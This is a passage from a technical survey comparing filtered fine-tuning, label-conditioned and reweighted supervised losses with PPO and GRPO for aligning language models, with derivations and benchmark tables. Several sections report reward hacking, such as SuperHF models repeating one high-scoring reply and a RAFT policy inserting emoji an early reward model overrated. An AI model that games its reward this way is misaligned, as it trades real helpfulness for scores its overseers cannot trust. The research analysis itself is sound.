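$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible answers by score. Let $u$, between 0 and 1, be the share of the reference model's probability that lies below a given answer. For a single sample, $u$ is uniform, and for the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ under that density. Since the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. For $n = 4$ this is $1.39 - 0.75$, or about 0.64 nats, and for $n = 32$ it is about 2.5.

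Earlier papers had used the formula as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, because its derivation assumes that each answer is very improbable. With the two pumpkin answers, the true divergence for $n = 4$ is 0.36. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. For long answers, which a model rarely repeats word for word, the bound is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of $n$ beats a single sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 80% for $n = 4$.

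All this applies to one round. If fine-tuning reproduced the best-of-four distribution perfectly, choosing the best of four answers again in the next round would be equivalent to best-of-16, with a bound of 1.84 nats. Ten such rounds would be equivalent to choosing the best of about a million answers, with a bound of 12.9 nats. Real fine-tuning falls short of this, but the arithmetic shows why repetition is attractive. Dong and colleagues point out that the extra reward from a larger $K$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log K}$, so sampling more answers in a single round soon adds little. Because the effect of each round compounds, taking small steps does not keep the model near its starting point, and in RAFT only stopping early or using the optional KL penalty does.

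### RAFT against PPO

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on HH-RLHF, a collection of 112,000 dialogues, each with one answer people chose and one they rejected. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chosen answers, trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs, and then ran RAFT and PPO, each starting from that fine-tuned model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out answers that people chose, so lower is better. The two measures of diversity are the share of distinct words in 100-word stretches and the share of distinct word pairs across all the answers.

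| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Different words | Different word pairs | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.77 | 3.78 | 0.597 | 0.250 | 145 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 | 0.597 | 0.262 | 128 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 | 0.598 | 0.265 | 125 |
| RAFT, $K = 8$ | 2.14 | 3.92 | 0.605 | 0.263 | 146 |
| RAFT, $K = 32$ | 2.29 | 4.03 | 0.611 | 0.258 | 156 |

Both methods exceeded 1.87, the score of the chosen answers in the dataset they started from. RAFT's clearest advantage is in perplexity, since it reached a similar or higher reward with less damage to the model's predictions. The two are about equal on diversity. RAFT's lead in reward depends on $K$, and with eight samples per prompt it scored just below the better PPO run. Seven people also compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred RAFT with $K = 32$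 to the weaker PPO model by 66 to 14, with 20 ties, but to the stronger one by only 44 to 32, a gap that chance could explain.

The comparison was uneven. RAFT adjusted the whole model, but PPO did not fit on the team's eight 48-gigabyte graphics processors, so they trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. They also tried only three KL penalties and two learning rates for PPO. The result shows that RAFT can match the PPO that a group with modest hardware could run, but not that it matches PPO at its best.

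That group also gains most from RAFT's low memory use. PPO normally keeps all four of its models loaded together. With RAFT, a developer can generate all the answers with the policy, replace it with the reward model to score them, and then unload the reward model before fine-tuning. Each stage needs only one model, so anyone who can fine-tune a model can also run RAFT on it. On the same hardware, a reward model of 7 billion parameters was too large for PPO, while RAFT could have used one of 13 billion. Loading and unloading models takes time, but RAFT still finished in 5 to 7 hours, against 8.7 for the fastest PPO run. Adding the KL penalty complicates the procedure slightly, because it requires the probabilities of each answer under both the current and the initial model, but these can also be computed one model at a time.

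### ReST and SuperHF

Sampling takes up much of the compute, and RAFT uses each batch only once. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, reuse each batch several times. In a "Grow" step, the model writes many answers to each prompt. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model on every answer that scores above a threshold, which rises from one step to the next, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1. The original demonstrations stay in the pool to keep the model from diverging. Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as the special case with a single Improve step per batch.

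The threshold also changes which answers each method keeps. If it were 1.0 in the pumpkin example, ReST would keep two answers where RAFT keeps one. If all the answers to a prompt were bad, ReST would keep none, while RAFT would still train on the least bad. But a common threshold makes sense only if a score means the same thing on every prompt. Dong and colleagues preferred to rank within a prompt because their reward model had learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

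Gulcehre and colleagues worked on machine translation, which has established scoring models. On German-to-English translation, the supervised baseline had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. One Grow step with four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step raised it to 83.1. PPO, with about as much data as one Grow step, reached 71.6. Its score on BLEU, an older measure of overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points while ReST's held steady, which suggests PPO was exploiting the reward model. Human raters preferred all the ReST versions to the baseline, but their rankings did not match the reward model's. They rated models with a single Grow step highest, so some of the later rise to 83.1 probably came from exploiting the reward model too.

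SuperHF, the method of Mukobi and colleagues, samples afresh far more often. The model writes a batch of answers, for example 16, takes one training step on the best of them and starts again. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tilde p\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the distribution of the answers that survived the filter. The first term is the SFT loss, apart from a constant. The second is a KL penalty, but in the opposite order from the one in RLHF. It therefore charges the policy heavily for abandoning answers that the starting model used to give.

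Without that penalty, a SuperHF model trained from LLaMA-7B earned the highest rewards but gave nearly the same answer to everything. With a penalty coefficient of 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower and the answers stayed almost as varied as the original model's. Mukobi and colleagues regard the collapse as a form of reward hacking, in which the model repeats one reply that the reward model scores highly. The habits they saw in various models included apologies attached to refusals, platitudes at the end of every answer, and claims to belong to a large company's technical support team.

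RAFT kept its variety without any penalty, probably partly because it started from a model already fine-tuned on dialogues, whereas SuperHF's collapse began from raw LLaMA. When Mukobi and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, a much wider range of penalties gave both high reward and varied answers. Reward hacking also occurred in RAFT. An early reward model gave higher scores to answers with emoji and the "#" sign, and the policy soon began inserting them at random. Dong and colleagues noticed that the filtered answers were losing diversity, and they removed the offending ones before training. This kind of failure is easier to catch in RAFT than in PPO because a person can read the training data before each update.

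SuperHF was also much easier to tune than PPO. Over 100 runs with different settings, reward rose in 85% of the SuperHF runs and 15% of the PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs diverged. With good settings, the two were about equally stable across random seeds. A SuperHF run took about six times as long as a PPO run, though the team had spent months and hundreds of runs getting PPO to work. SuperHF earned the highest overall rating among eight models when GPT-4 judged their answers. In direct comparison, however, it lost to a model that the team had fine-tuned on the preferred answers from about 50,000 preference pairs, with no reward model and no sampling.

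### What is lost with the bad answers

RAFT, ReST and SuperHF all discard the answers that score badly. The harm from this is easier to measure when answers can be checked for correctness, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics. Two years after RAFT, several of its inventors compared it with newer algorithms in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The model wrote four solutions to each problem. REINFORCE, the classical algorithm in the comparison, gives right answers a weight of +1 and wrong ones −1. The figures are average accuracies on three mathematical benchmarks.

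| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT roughly equalled PPO on one model and came within a point of it on the other. After the first update in a round, the sampled answers come from a slightly outdated policy, and RAFT++ corrects for this as PPO does, using the ratio of new to old probabilities and clipping that ratio. RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models.

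Xiong and colleagues also found that wrong answers can harm training. When all four solutions to a problem are wrong, REINFORCE makes them all less likely and has no correct solution to reinforce. GRPO gets no training signal from such problems, and dropping them from REINFORCE's training data produced most of GRPO's improvement over REINFORCE. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO also does, made little difference.

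RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, but then it slowed and GRPO overtook it. The RAFT++ model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, had fallen sharply. A model with low entropy writes much the same solution each time, so the filter has less to choose from. When the team loosened the upper limit on probability increases, entropy fell less and later progress slowed less.

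Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two kinds of feedback by training one copy of a model only to raise the probability of its correct answers and another only to lower the probability of its wrong ones. They measured Pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on correct answers improved Pass@1, but with more than eight attempts the model did worse than before training. Training only to lower the probability of wrong answers improved Pass@$k$ at nearly every $k$ up to 256 and often matched PPO and GRPO.

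They explain this by how training shifts probability between tokens. Raising the probability of a sampled token lowers that of every other token, including good alternatives, so repeated success narrows the model to the solutions it happened to find early. Lowering the probability of a wrong token raises that of the alternatives, in proportion to how probable they already were. In the pumpkin example, RAFT would make the bursting answer more probable, partly at the expense of the answer in which the ball punches through. Penalising the magnet answer would make both more probable. This works only if the model already favours something sensible, and Zhu and colleagues say that the method refines existing knowledge and does not introduce new behaviour.

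Later work supports the general pattern and limits the strongest claim. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves that, when rewards are right-or-wrong and the average advantage is zero, training only on positive samples lowers entropy and training only on negative samples raises it. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same effect on open-ended questions, which are closer to those RLHF deals with. But *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on either kind alone damages reasoning, and that the benefit of using only negative samples is limited to certain models. Full reinforcement learning also reduces variety. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), fifteen more epochs raised Pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but reduced Pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

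The damage from filtering may be worst in weak models. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 36.0% on English mathematics tests after RAFT and 37.3% after GRPO. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters collapsed into very short answers within 20 steps of RAFT and scored 8.7%, down from 19.8% before training, while GRPO raised its score to 25.6%. Carrino and colleagues blame the lack of negative feedback. Their reward may also have contributed, because it gave a tenth of a point for correct formatting. When all eight answers to a problem were wrong, their version of RAFT would have trained the model on a well-formatted wrong answer, and this happens often with a weak model.

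### A substitute for reinforcement learning or a simple form of it

Xiong and colleagues call RAFT "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for training language models after pretraining, and Gulcehre and colleagues present ReST as reinforcement learning on a growing dataset. Mukobi and colleagues say that they have replaced reinforcement learning with a supervised loss. The mathematics favours the first description, at least for the start of each round. Suppose a filter keeps every answer with a reward above $\tau$. The probability that the policy's answer passes has the gradient

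$$\nabla_\theta\,P_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(r(x,y)>\tau\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y)>\tau\}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest. The right-hand side is the SFT gradient on the surviving answers, up to scale. Immediately after sampling, then, a step of filtered fine-tuning is a step of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0. As training on the same batch continues, the policy moves away from the one that wrote the answers and the equality fails. RAFT++ corrects for that, and what still separates it from PPO is mainly the missing penalty for bad answers.

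Respectable derivations also support the other side. Mukobi and colleagues obtain the RLHF objective by treating the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, with no mention of actions or returns. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) derives a version of ReST from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between weighting samples and refitting the model to them, although it presents this as a way of doing reinforcement learning. One can write the same update in either set of terms, so the derivations cannot settle the matter.

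A developer learns more from a method's parts than from its name. Iterated filtering doesn't use a value model or advantages, and it doesn't train against bad answers. It still needs a reward model or an automatic checker, as well as fresh samples from the model as it changes. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why fresh samples are needed. A loss without negative examples is stable, but it keeps the policy close to the distribution that produced the samples, so progress soon depends on sampling again. Samples from a stronger model can replace the policy's own. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-Neo-2.7B reached a reward of 0.74 when it trained on LLaMA-7B's best answers and 0.21 when it trained on its own. But LLaMA-7B was itself being trained with RAFT at the time, so feedback and sampling were still needed for the teacher.

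Filtering therefore counts as a substitute for PPO, and there is fairly good evidence that it can achieve most of what PPO achieves. This evidence only weakly supports the claim that a fixed set of demonstrations could do the same. Some developers now combine filtering with reinforcement learning instead of treating it as an alternative. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses a reward filter to choose promising partial solutions and then trains on new completions of them with online reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains models to operate a computer, first runs several rounds of fine-tuning on task attempts that passed a check, and then switches to reinforcement learning "to break through the capability plateau".

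## The view that feedback should label or weight the training examples

A filter reduces each score to a decision to keep an answer or throw it away. Some researchers think this wastes information and have proposed two ways to train on all the scored answers with a supervised loss. A developer can write each answer's score into the prompt, so that the model learns what good and bad answers look like, and then prompt the model for a good answer when using it. The developer can instead multiply the loss on each answer by a weight that grows with its score.

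### Good and bad in one text

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put both answers of a preference pair into a single training text. For the cannonball question, it could look like this:

> What happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed? Bad: The ball bounces off, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Good: The pumpkin bursts and pieces fly everywhere.

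The model trains on this with the usual next-token loss, except that the loss skips the feedback words, which the model never needs to produce. When the model is in use, the developer adds "Good:" after the question. The magnet answer is still in the training data, but only as an example of what "Bad" means. Other templates put the good answer first or word the comparison more fully. The two answers in a pair are often so alike that the model could do well by copying one from the other, so the team randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens.

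Liu and colleagues hired 75 people to compare Chain of Hindsight with other methods, including their own PPO model and conditional SFT, a simpler labelling method that puts one label before one answer. Some of the judgements were ties.

| Compared with | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Summaries: other preferred | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Dialogue: other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
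| SFT | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| PPO | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Chain of Hindsight won every comparison, but on summaries its lead over PPO (14.5 points) was almost as large as its lead over SFT (15.8). PPO had apparently improved very little on SFT, whereas OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT to its SFT counterpart 73% of the time. Liu and colleagues say they tuned PPO for the best results they could get, and their models were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the tasks or the models may explain the difference. Even so, beating a PPO model that is barely better than SFT is weak evidence that labels can replace reinforcement learning. The smallest models also did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with SFT, and its advantage appeared only as the models grew.

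### SteerLM's numerical labels

"Good" and "bad" leave out how good an answer is and in what respect. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, use seven scores from 0 to 9. (They worked at NVIDIA and are not the team that developed RAFT.) Each label is a line of text made of entries such as "quality:6". Their example gives an answer 6 for quality, 5 for helpfulness, 9 for humour, and 0 for creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. The method has four steps:

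1. Train a model to predict the label from a prompt and an answer. The training data come from Open Assistant, a collection of 48,800 conversations that volunteers had scored.
2. Use this predictor to label other data, including HH-RLHF, which has preference pairs but no scores of this kind.
3. Fine-tune a language model to produce each answer given the prompt and the label. The loss is the SFT loss with the label $v$ as an extra condition, $-\mathbb{E}\,[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,v)]$.
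4. Ask the new model for answers of quality 9, have the predictor score what it writes, and fine-tune again on those answers.

In the fourth step, each answer is labeled with the quality score the predictor gives it, rather than the score the developer requested. If the developer requests quality 9 and the predictor scores the answer at 6, the answer becomes another example of quality 6, so it doesn't distort the meaning of the top label.

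GPT-4 graded a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model and ChatGPT 3.5 on 80 prompts, and SteerLM's total score was 104.2% of ChatGPT's. Twelve volunteers also ranked SteerLM first, with ratings that imply a 59% win rate over ChatGPT, although the margins of error overlapped. These results don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the RLHF models in the comparison were built on different pretrained models. SteerLM's answers were also about 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers.

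The team's tests of each component are more informative. Plain SFT on all the Open Assistant conversations reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's total, and adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%. But training on only the 3,400 examples with the highest quality score reached 98.1%, so discarding the weaker answers worked slightly better than keeping them with human labels. Labels from the predictor did better still, at 102.7%. Dong and colleagues think this is because the predictor evens out the differences between strict and lenient volunteers. The fourth step added only half a point.

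*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a later NVIDIA study, comes closer to a fair test. It trained the Llama 3 70B base model with SteerLM, PPO and DPO, using the same reward model for all three. MT-Bench is graded out of 10, and the other columns are percentages.

| Method | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
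| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2 | 31.1 | 39.3 |

SteerLM roughly matched PPO, but neither was clearly better than SFT. PPO's lead over SFT on AlpacaEval is well within the margin of error, and the team had used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep. The training prompts also differed between methods. SFT was hard to beat here because a strong model had written most of its demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues used only Open Assistant, whose answers vary much more in quality, SFT scored 6.75 on MT-Bench and SteerLM scored 7.44. This is what one would expect if labels help mainly by separating good answers from bad ones, which makes little difference when nearly all the answers are good.

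### ALT's labels in words

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) writes the labels in ordinary language, because a pretrained model has seen the word "excellent" many times but has to learn what a label such as "quality:9" means during fine-tuning. Its method, ALT, also collects new answers as training goes on. In each round of training for summarisation, the language model writes 96 summaries of each of 2,048 posts. A reward model ranks the summaries of each post and divides them into fifths, called "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" and "Horrible". The language model then trains on two summaries from each fifth, with the label in front of the post. In the next round, the team requests "Excellent" summaries and ranks them the same way.

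The wording of the labels mattered. The team compared ALT with its own version of Quark, a 2022 method that marks each fifth with a new token. With GPT-4 as judge, Quark's summaries won 36% of comparisons with PPO's, and ALT's won 50%. ALT's summaries were also a third shorter than PPO's. Quark's summaries lost to PPO's despite scoring higher with the reward model, which is another reason not to treat that score as a measure of preference.

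Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that ALT matched PPO with about 20% of the training samples, counting each prompt as one sample (19,000 against 116,000). But ALT generated and scored 96 summaries per prompt, about 1.8 million in total, so it did not necessarily need less computation.

They also compared ALT with PPO on toxic language. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt from a GPT-2 model and recorded the toxicity of the worst, as scored by Google's Perspective tool. The average was 0.218 for PPO and 0.082 for ALT, which is 62% lower. The PPO figure comes from an earlier paper that used an older version of Perspective. When the team rescored Quark with the new version, its figure fell from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's figure fell by the same proportion, ALT's would be about 50% lower.

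ALT also did well when a language model replaced the reward model, as long as the labels came from a short list. The team had GPT-3.5 sort answers to users' questions into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". After 20 rounds, the number of answers in the best category had risen by 49% and the number of harmful ones had halved. A version with SteerLM-style numerical labels became less harmful partly by becoming less helpful. GPT-3.5 both labelled the answers and judged the results, so these figures show that the model learned to give answers that GPT-3.5 rates highly.

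Training failed when GPT-3.5 instead wrote free-form comments on summaries. The resulting model won 51% of comparisons against the SFT model it started from and 33% against the PPO model. Abadal Lloret and colleagues suspect this was because GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. Another likely reason is that free-form comments rarely repeat, so the model has little chance to learn what any of them means, including the one the developer will use to request good answers.

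### When the requested label is rare or absent

The same difficulty can arise with any label. Suppose that $a$ is a label and $P(y\mid x)$ is the distribution of answers in the training data. Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what a perfectly trained model would produce on request:

$$P(y\mid a,x)=\frac{P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)}{P(a\mid x)}$$

Suppose half the answers to the pumpkin question hedge, 30% say the ball punches a hole and 20% say the pumpkin bursts. Raters call the hedges good 20% of the time, the hole answers 60% and the burst answers 90%, so 46% of answers are labeled "good". A model asked for a good answer then hedges with probability $0.2\times0.5/0.46$, or 0.22, and gives each of the other two answers with probability 0.39.

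The formula also implies that no answer's probability can rise by a factor of more than $1/P(a\mid x)$, which is about 2.2 here, because $P(a\mid x,y)$ cannot exceed 1. A common label therefore cannot change the model's behaviour much. A label given to one answer in a hundred could raise an answer's probability up to a hundredfold, but a dataset of 10,000 answers would contain only 100 examples of it. If no answer has the label, the formula divides zero by zero, so the training data do not constrain what the model does when someone requests that label, and the model can only extrapolate from other labels.

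A label may also be common overall but absent from hard questions. If every answer to a hard question scored 6 or less, the model learned what "quality:9" means only from easy questions. When asked for a 9 on a hard question, it may reproduce the tone and layout of good answers without being correct more often. None of these studies tested this directly.

SteerLM's results show that a model may follow an extreme request only weakly. On 100 prompts written to provoke offensive replies, the average toxicity of its answers rose only from 0.063 to 0.104 when the requested toxicity went from 0 to 9. Very toxic answers may have been rare in the training data, although Dong and colleagues did not examine this. Wang and colleagues note that nothing in the original method makes the answers match the requested scores. They also got better answers by asking for medium complexity and length than by asking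 for the maximum.

ALT avoids rare labels by making them relative. It labels the best fifth of each post's summaries "Excellent", so there are always examples, and the team found it crucial to rank each post's summaries separately. In the first round, however, "Excellent" means only the best fifth of what the SFT model can write. By the formula, asking for an "Excellent" summary can raise an answer's probability at most fivefold. Going further requires repeated sampling, so ALT depends on fresh samples nearly as much as RAFT does. SteerLM can work without fresh samples, but then its best answers are limited by what the dataset contains. SteerLM-style labels are still used as a baseline. *Steerable by Design* (2026), for instance, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations with such labels in the prompt.

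### From the optimal policy to a weighted loss

With weights, the developer does not have to request anything in use. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, derive theirs from the exact solution $\pi^*$ of the RLHF objective, in a method called Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR). Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$. VAR minimises the forward one:

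$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

Training cannot change the first term. Minimising the rest is ordinary SFT on answers sampled from $\pi^*$, but nobody can sample from $\pi^*$. Importance sampling gets round this by taking samples from the reference model instead and multiplying each by the ratio of the two probabilities:

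$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves an SFT loss with a weight on each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAR}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

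A policy flexible enough to match $\pi^*$ exactly would do so under either divergence. If the policy is less flexible, the two divergences lead to different compromises, and VAR, like SFT, pushes the policy to cover every answer that $\pi^*$ gives fairly often.

Suppose the reference model gives the three pumpkin answers with the same probabilities as before, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Each answer's target probability, under $\pi^*$, is its reference probability times its weight.

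| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight, $\beta=1$ | Target, $\beta=1$ | Weight, $\beta=0.5$ | Target, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many factors are unknown | 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| The ball punches a hole | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| The pumpkin bursts | 0.2 | 2 | 2.65 | 0.53 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

As $\beta$ falls, more of the weight goes to the top-scoring answer, and in the limit the method becomes a filter that keeps only that answer. A small $\beta$ therefore has much the same drawback as a rare label, because the model learns mostly from a few examples. The method also cannot train the model on an answer that is missing from the data, however high its reward would have been.

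All the weights are positive, which Du and colleagues consider a major advantage. With a negative weight, the loss keeps falling as the answer's probability approaches zero, so it has no lower bound and training can become unstable. However, with only positive weights, no term in the loss directly penalizes a bad answer. The hedge's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.18 only because the better answers have larger weights and the probabilities must add up to one. If the hedge were the only answer to that question in the data, VAR would make it more probable.

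In one of the two main experiments, each prompt did come with a single answer. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers to each prompt from various language models, and trained VAR on only the highest-rated answer to each. This is filtering, with weights that make some prompts count more than others. The derivation assumes that the reference model wrote the answers, but they came from other models.

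### The problem of the normaliser

The weight still contains $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute exactly. Du and colleagues estimate it from the other examples in the same small batch, usually of eight. For prompt $x_i$, they score all the answers in the batch as if each were a reply to $x_i$, and compute

$$\hat Z(x_i)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(r(x_i,y_j)/\beta\big)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)$$

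where $B$ is the batch size. An average of this form is correct, up to a constant, if the answers $y_j$ are a uniform random sample of all possible answers, and Du and colleagues assume that they are when the batch is large enough. But almost every text in a uniform sample would be gibberish. The actual batch contains one reply to $x_i$ and seven replies to unrelated questions.

This matters because the reference model gives those seven replies almost no probability. Suppose the true reply is 100 tokens long and its tokens cost one nat each, so that its probability is $e^{-100}$. An equally long reply to another question, at two nats per token, has probability $e^{-200}$. Unless the rewards differ by something like $100\beta$, the prompt's own answer makes up practically the whole sum. The weight is then

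$$\frac{\exp\big(r(x_i,y_i)/\beta\big)}{\hat Z(x_i)}\;\approx\;\frac{B}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

and the reward has cancelled out. What remains is a weight of about $10^{44}$ that favours answers the reference model finds unlikely. Hardly any training run could use such numbers, so the code presumably rescales the probabilities in some way that the formula does not show. As published, however, the estimate removes the very quantity that the weights are supposed to carry.

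Du and colleagues defend the estimate by showing that its variance falls as the batch grows, but a low-variance estimate can still be wrong. They also tried a version that needs more computation, sampling eight answers from the reference model for each prompt. It averaged 68.3% on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning, against 68.4% with the batch estimate. Batches of two and four gave 67.5% and 68.3%. They conclude that the batch estimate is good enough. However, the scores would also be this close if the weights had little effect and most of the benefit came from fine-tuning on good answers. Training a model on the same answers with every weight set to 1 would settle the question, but the tables of average scores do not include one.

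SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced a year earlier, handles the normaliser more carefully and combines labels with weights. The target is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the requested label. The labelled model writes ten answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a weight proportional to its target probability divided by the probability with which the model wrote it. The ten weights add up to one, so each answer is weighted only against other answers to the same prompt. The method then subtracts from each weight the share that the current model already gives to that answer. With the VAR targets at $\beta=1$, the three pumpkin answers would get net weights of about −0.32, −0.01 and +0.33. The subtraction doesn't change the average update, because raising some probabilities already lowers the rest, but it reduces the noise from using only ten samples. Two rounds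 raised SteerLM's MT-Bench score from 8.17 to 8.28 and barely changed the other scores.

### VAR against DPO and GRPO

VAR's reported results are good, however much the weights contribute to them. Du and colleagues trained ten Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 8,500 examples from OffsetBias, a preference dataset designed to counter common faults in reward models, such as overrating long responses. They trained each model twice, starting once from its pretrained version and once from an SFT version. On HH-RLHF prompts, they report that VAR did 7.16% better than DPO on average and had a higher mean reward in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

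The reward model that scored these tests also weighted VAR's training examples, which gives VAR an advantage over DPO. The reward model also makes obvious mistakes. When asked how to look up how much gas a car can hold, the VAR model suggested checking the manual or asking the manufacturer and scored 31.7, while a DPO model's long digression on liquefied gas regulations scored 60.8. This error favoured DPO, whose answers were about twice as long as VAR's when both started from an SFT model, but it still shows how unreliable the weights can be.

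Other judges gave VAR a smaller or less consistent lead. When GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, VAR had a higher win rate than DPO on most models, sometimes by a lot. Starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, VAR won 71% of the time and DPO 49%. On standard chat benchmarks, DPO was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2.0 (8.7% to 8.3%), and VAR was ahead on Arena-Hard (10.8% to 8.6%).

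The comparison with GRPO covers two models:

| Model | GRPO: mean reward | VAR: mean reward | GRPO: time per epoch | VAR: time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.2 | 67.3 | 174 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Llama3.2-3B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 188 minutes | 37 minutes |

Du and colleagues describe VAR as over five times faster than GRPO. This holds for the Llama model, where GRPO also needed a round of SFT first to train stably. On the Qwen model, VAR was about four times faster and GRPO scored slightly higher. VAR also computes its rewards before training and stores them on disk, so the time per epoch probably excludes this step. With a batch size of eight, it computes eight rewards per example. VAR would very likely still be faster with this step included, since scoring existing answers takes much less time than generating new ones.

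### Ranking losses and DEFT

Ranking losses use the order of the answers and ignore the size of the scores. Two well-known examples are RRHF (2023) and PRO (2024), which both add a ranking term to the SFT loss on the best answer. Let $p_i$ be the policy's average log-probability per token for answer $i$. RRHF adds a penalty of $\max(0,\,p_i-p_j)$ whenever answer $i$ ranks below answer $j$. If the magnet answer has an average of −0.9 and the bursting answer −1.2, the penalty is 0.3, and it disappears once the bursting answer is at least as probable. With the answers numbered from best to worst, PRO's ranking term in its basic form is

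$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n}e^{p_i}}$$

It compares the best answer with all the others, removes it, then compares the second best with the rest, and so on. Both methods train the model directly against bad answers, which VAR does not do. They also include an SFT term, absent from DPO, that keeps raising the probability of the best answer.

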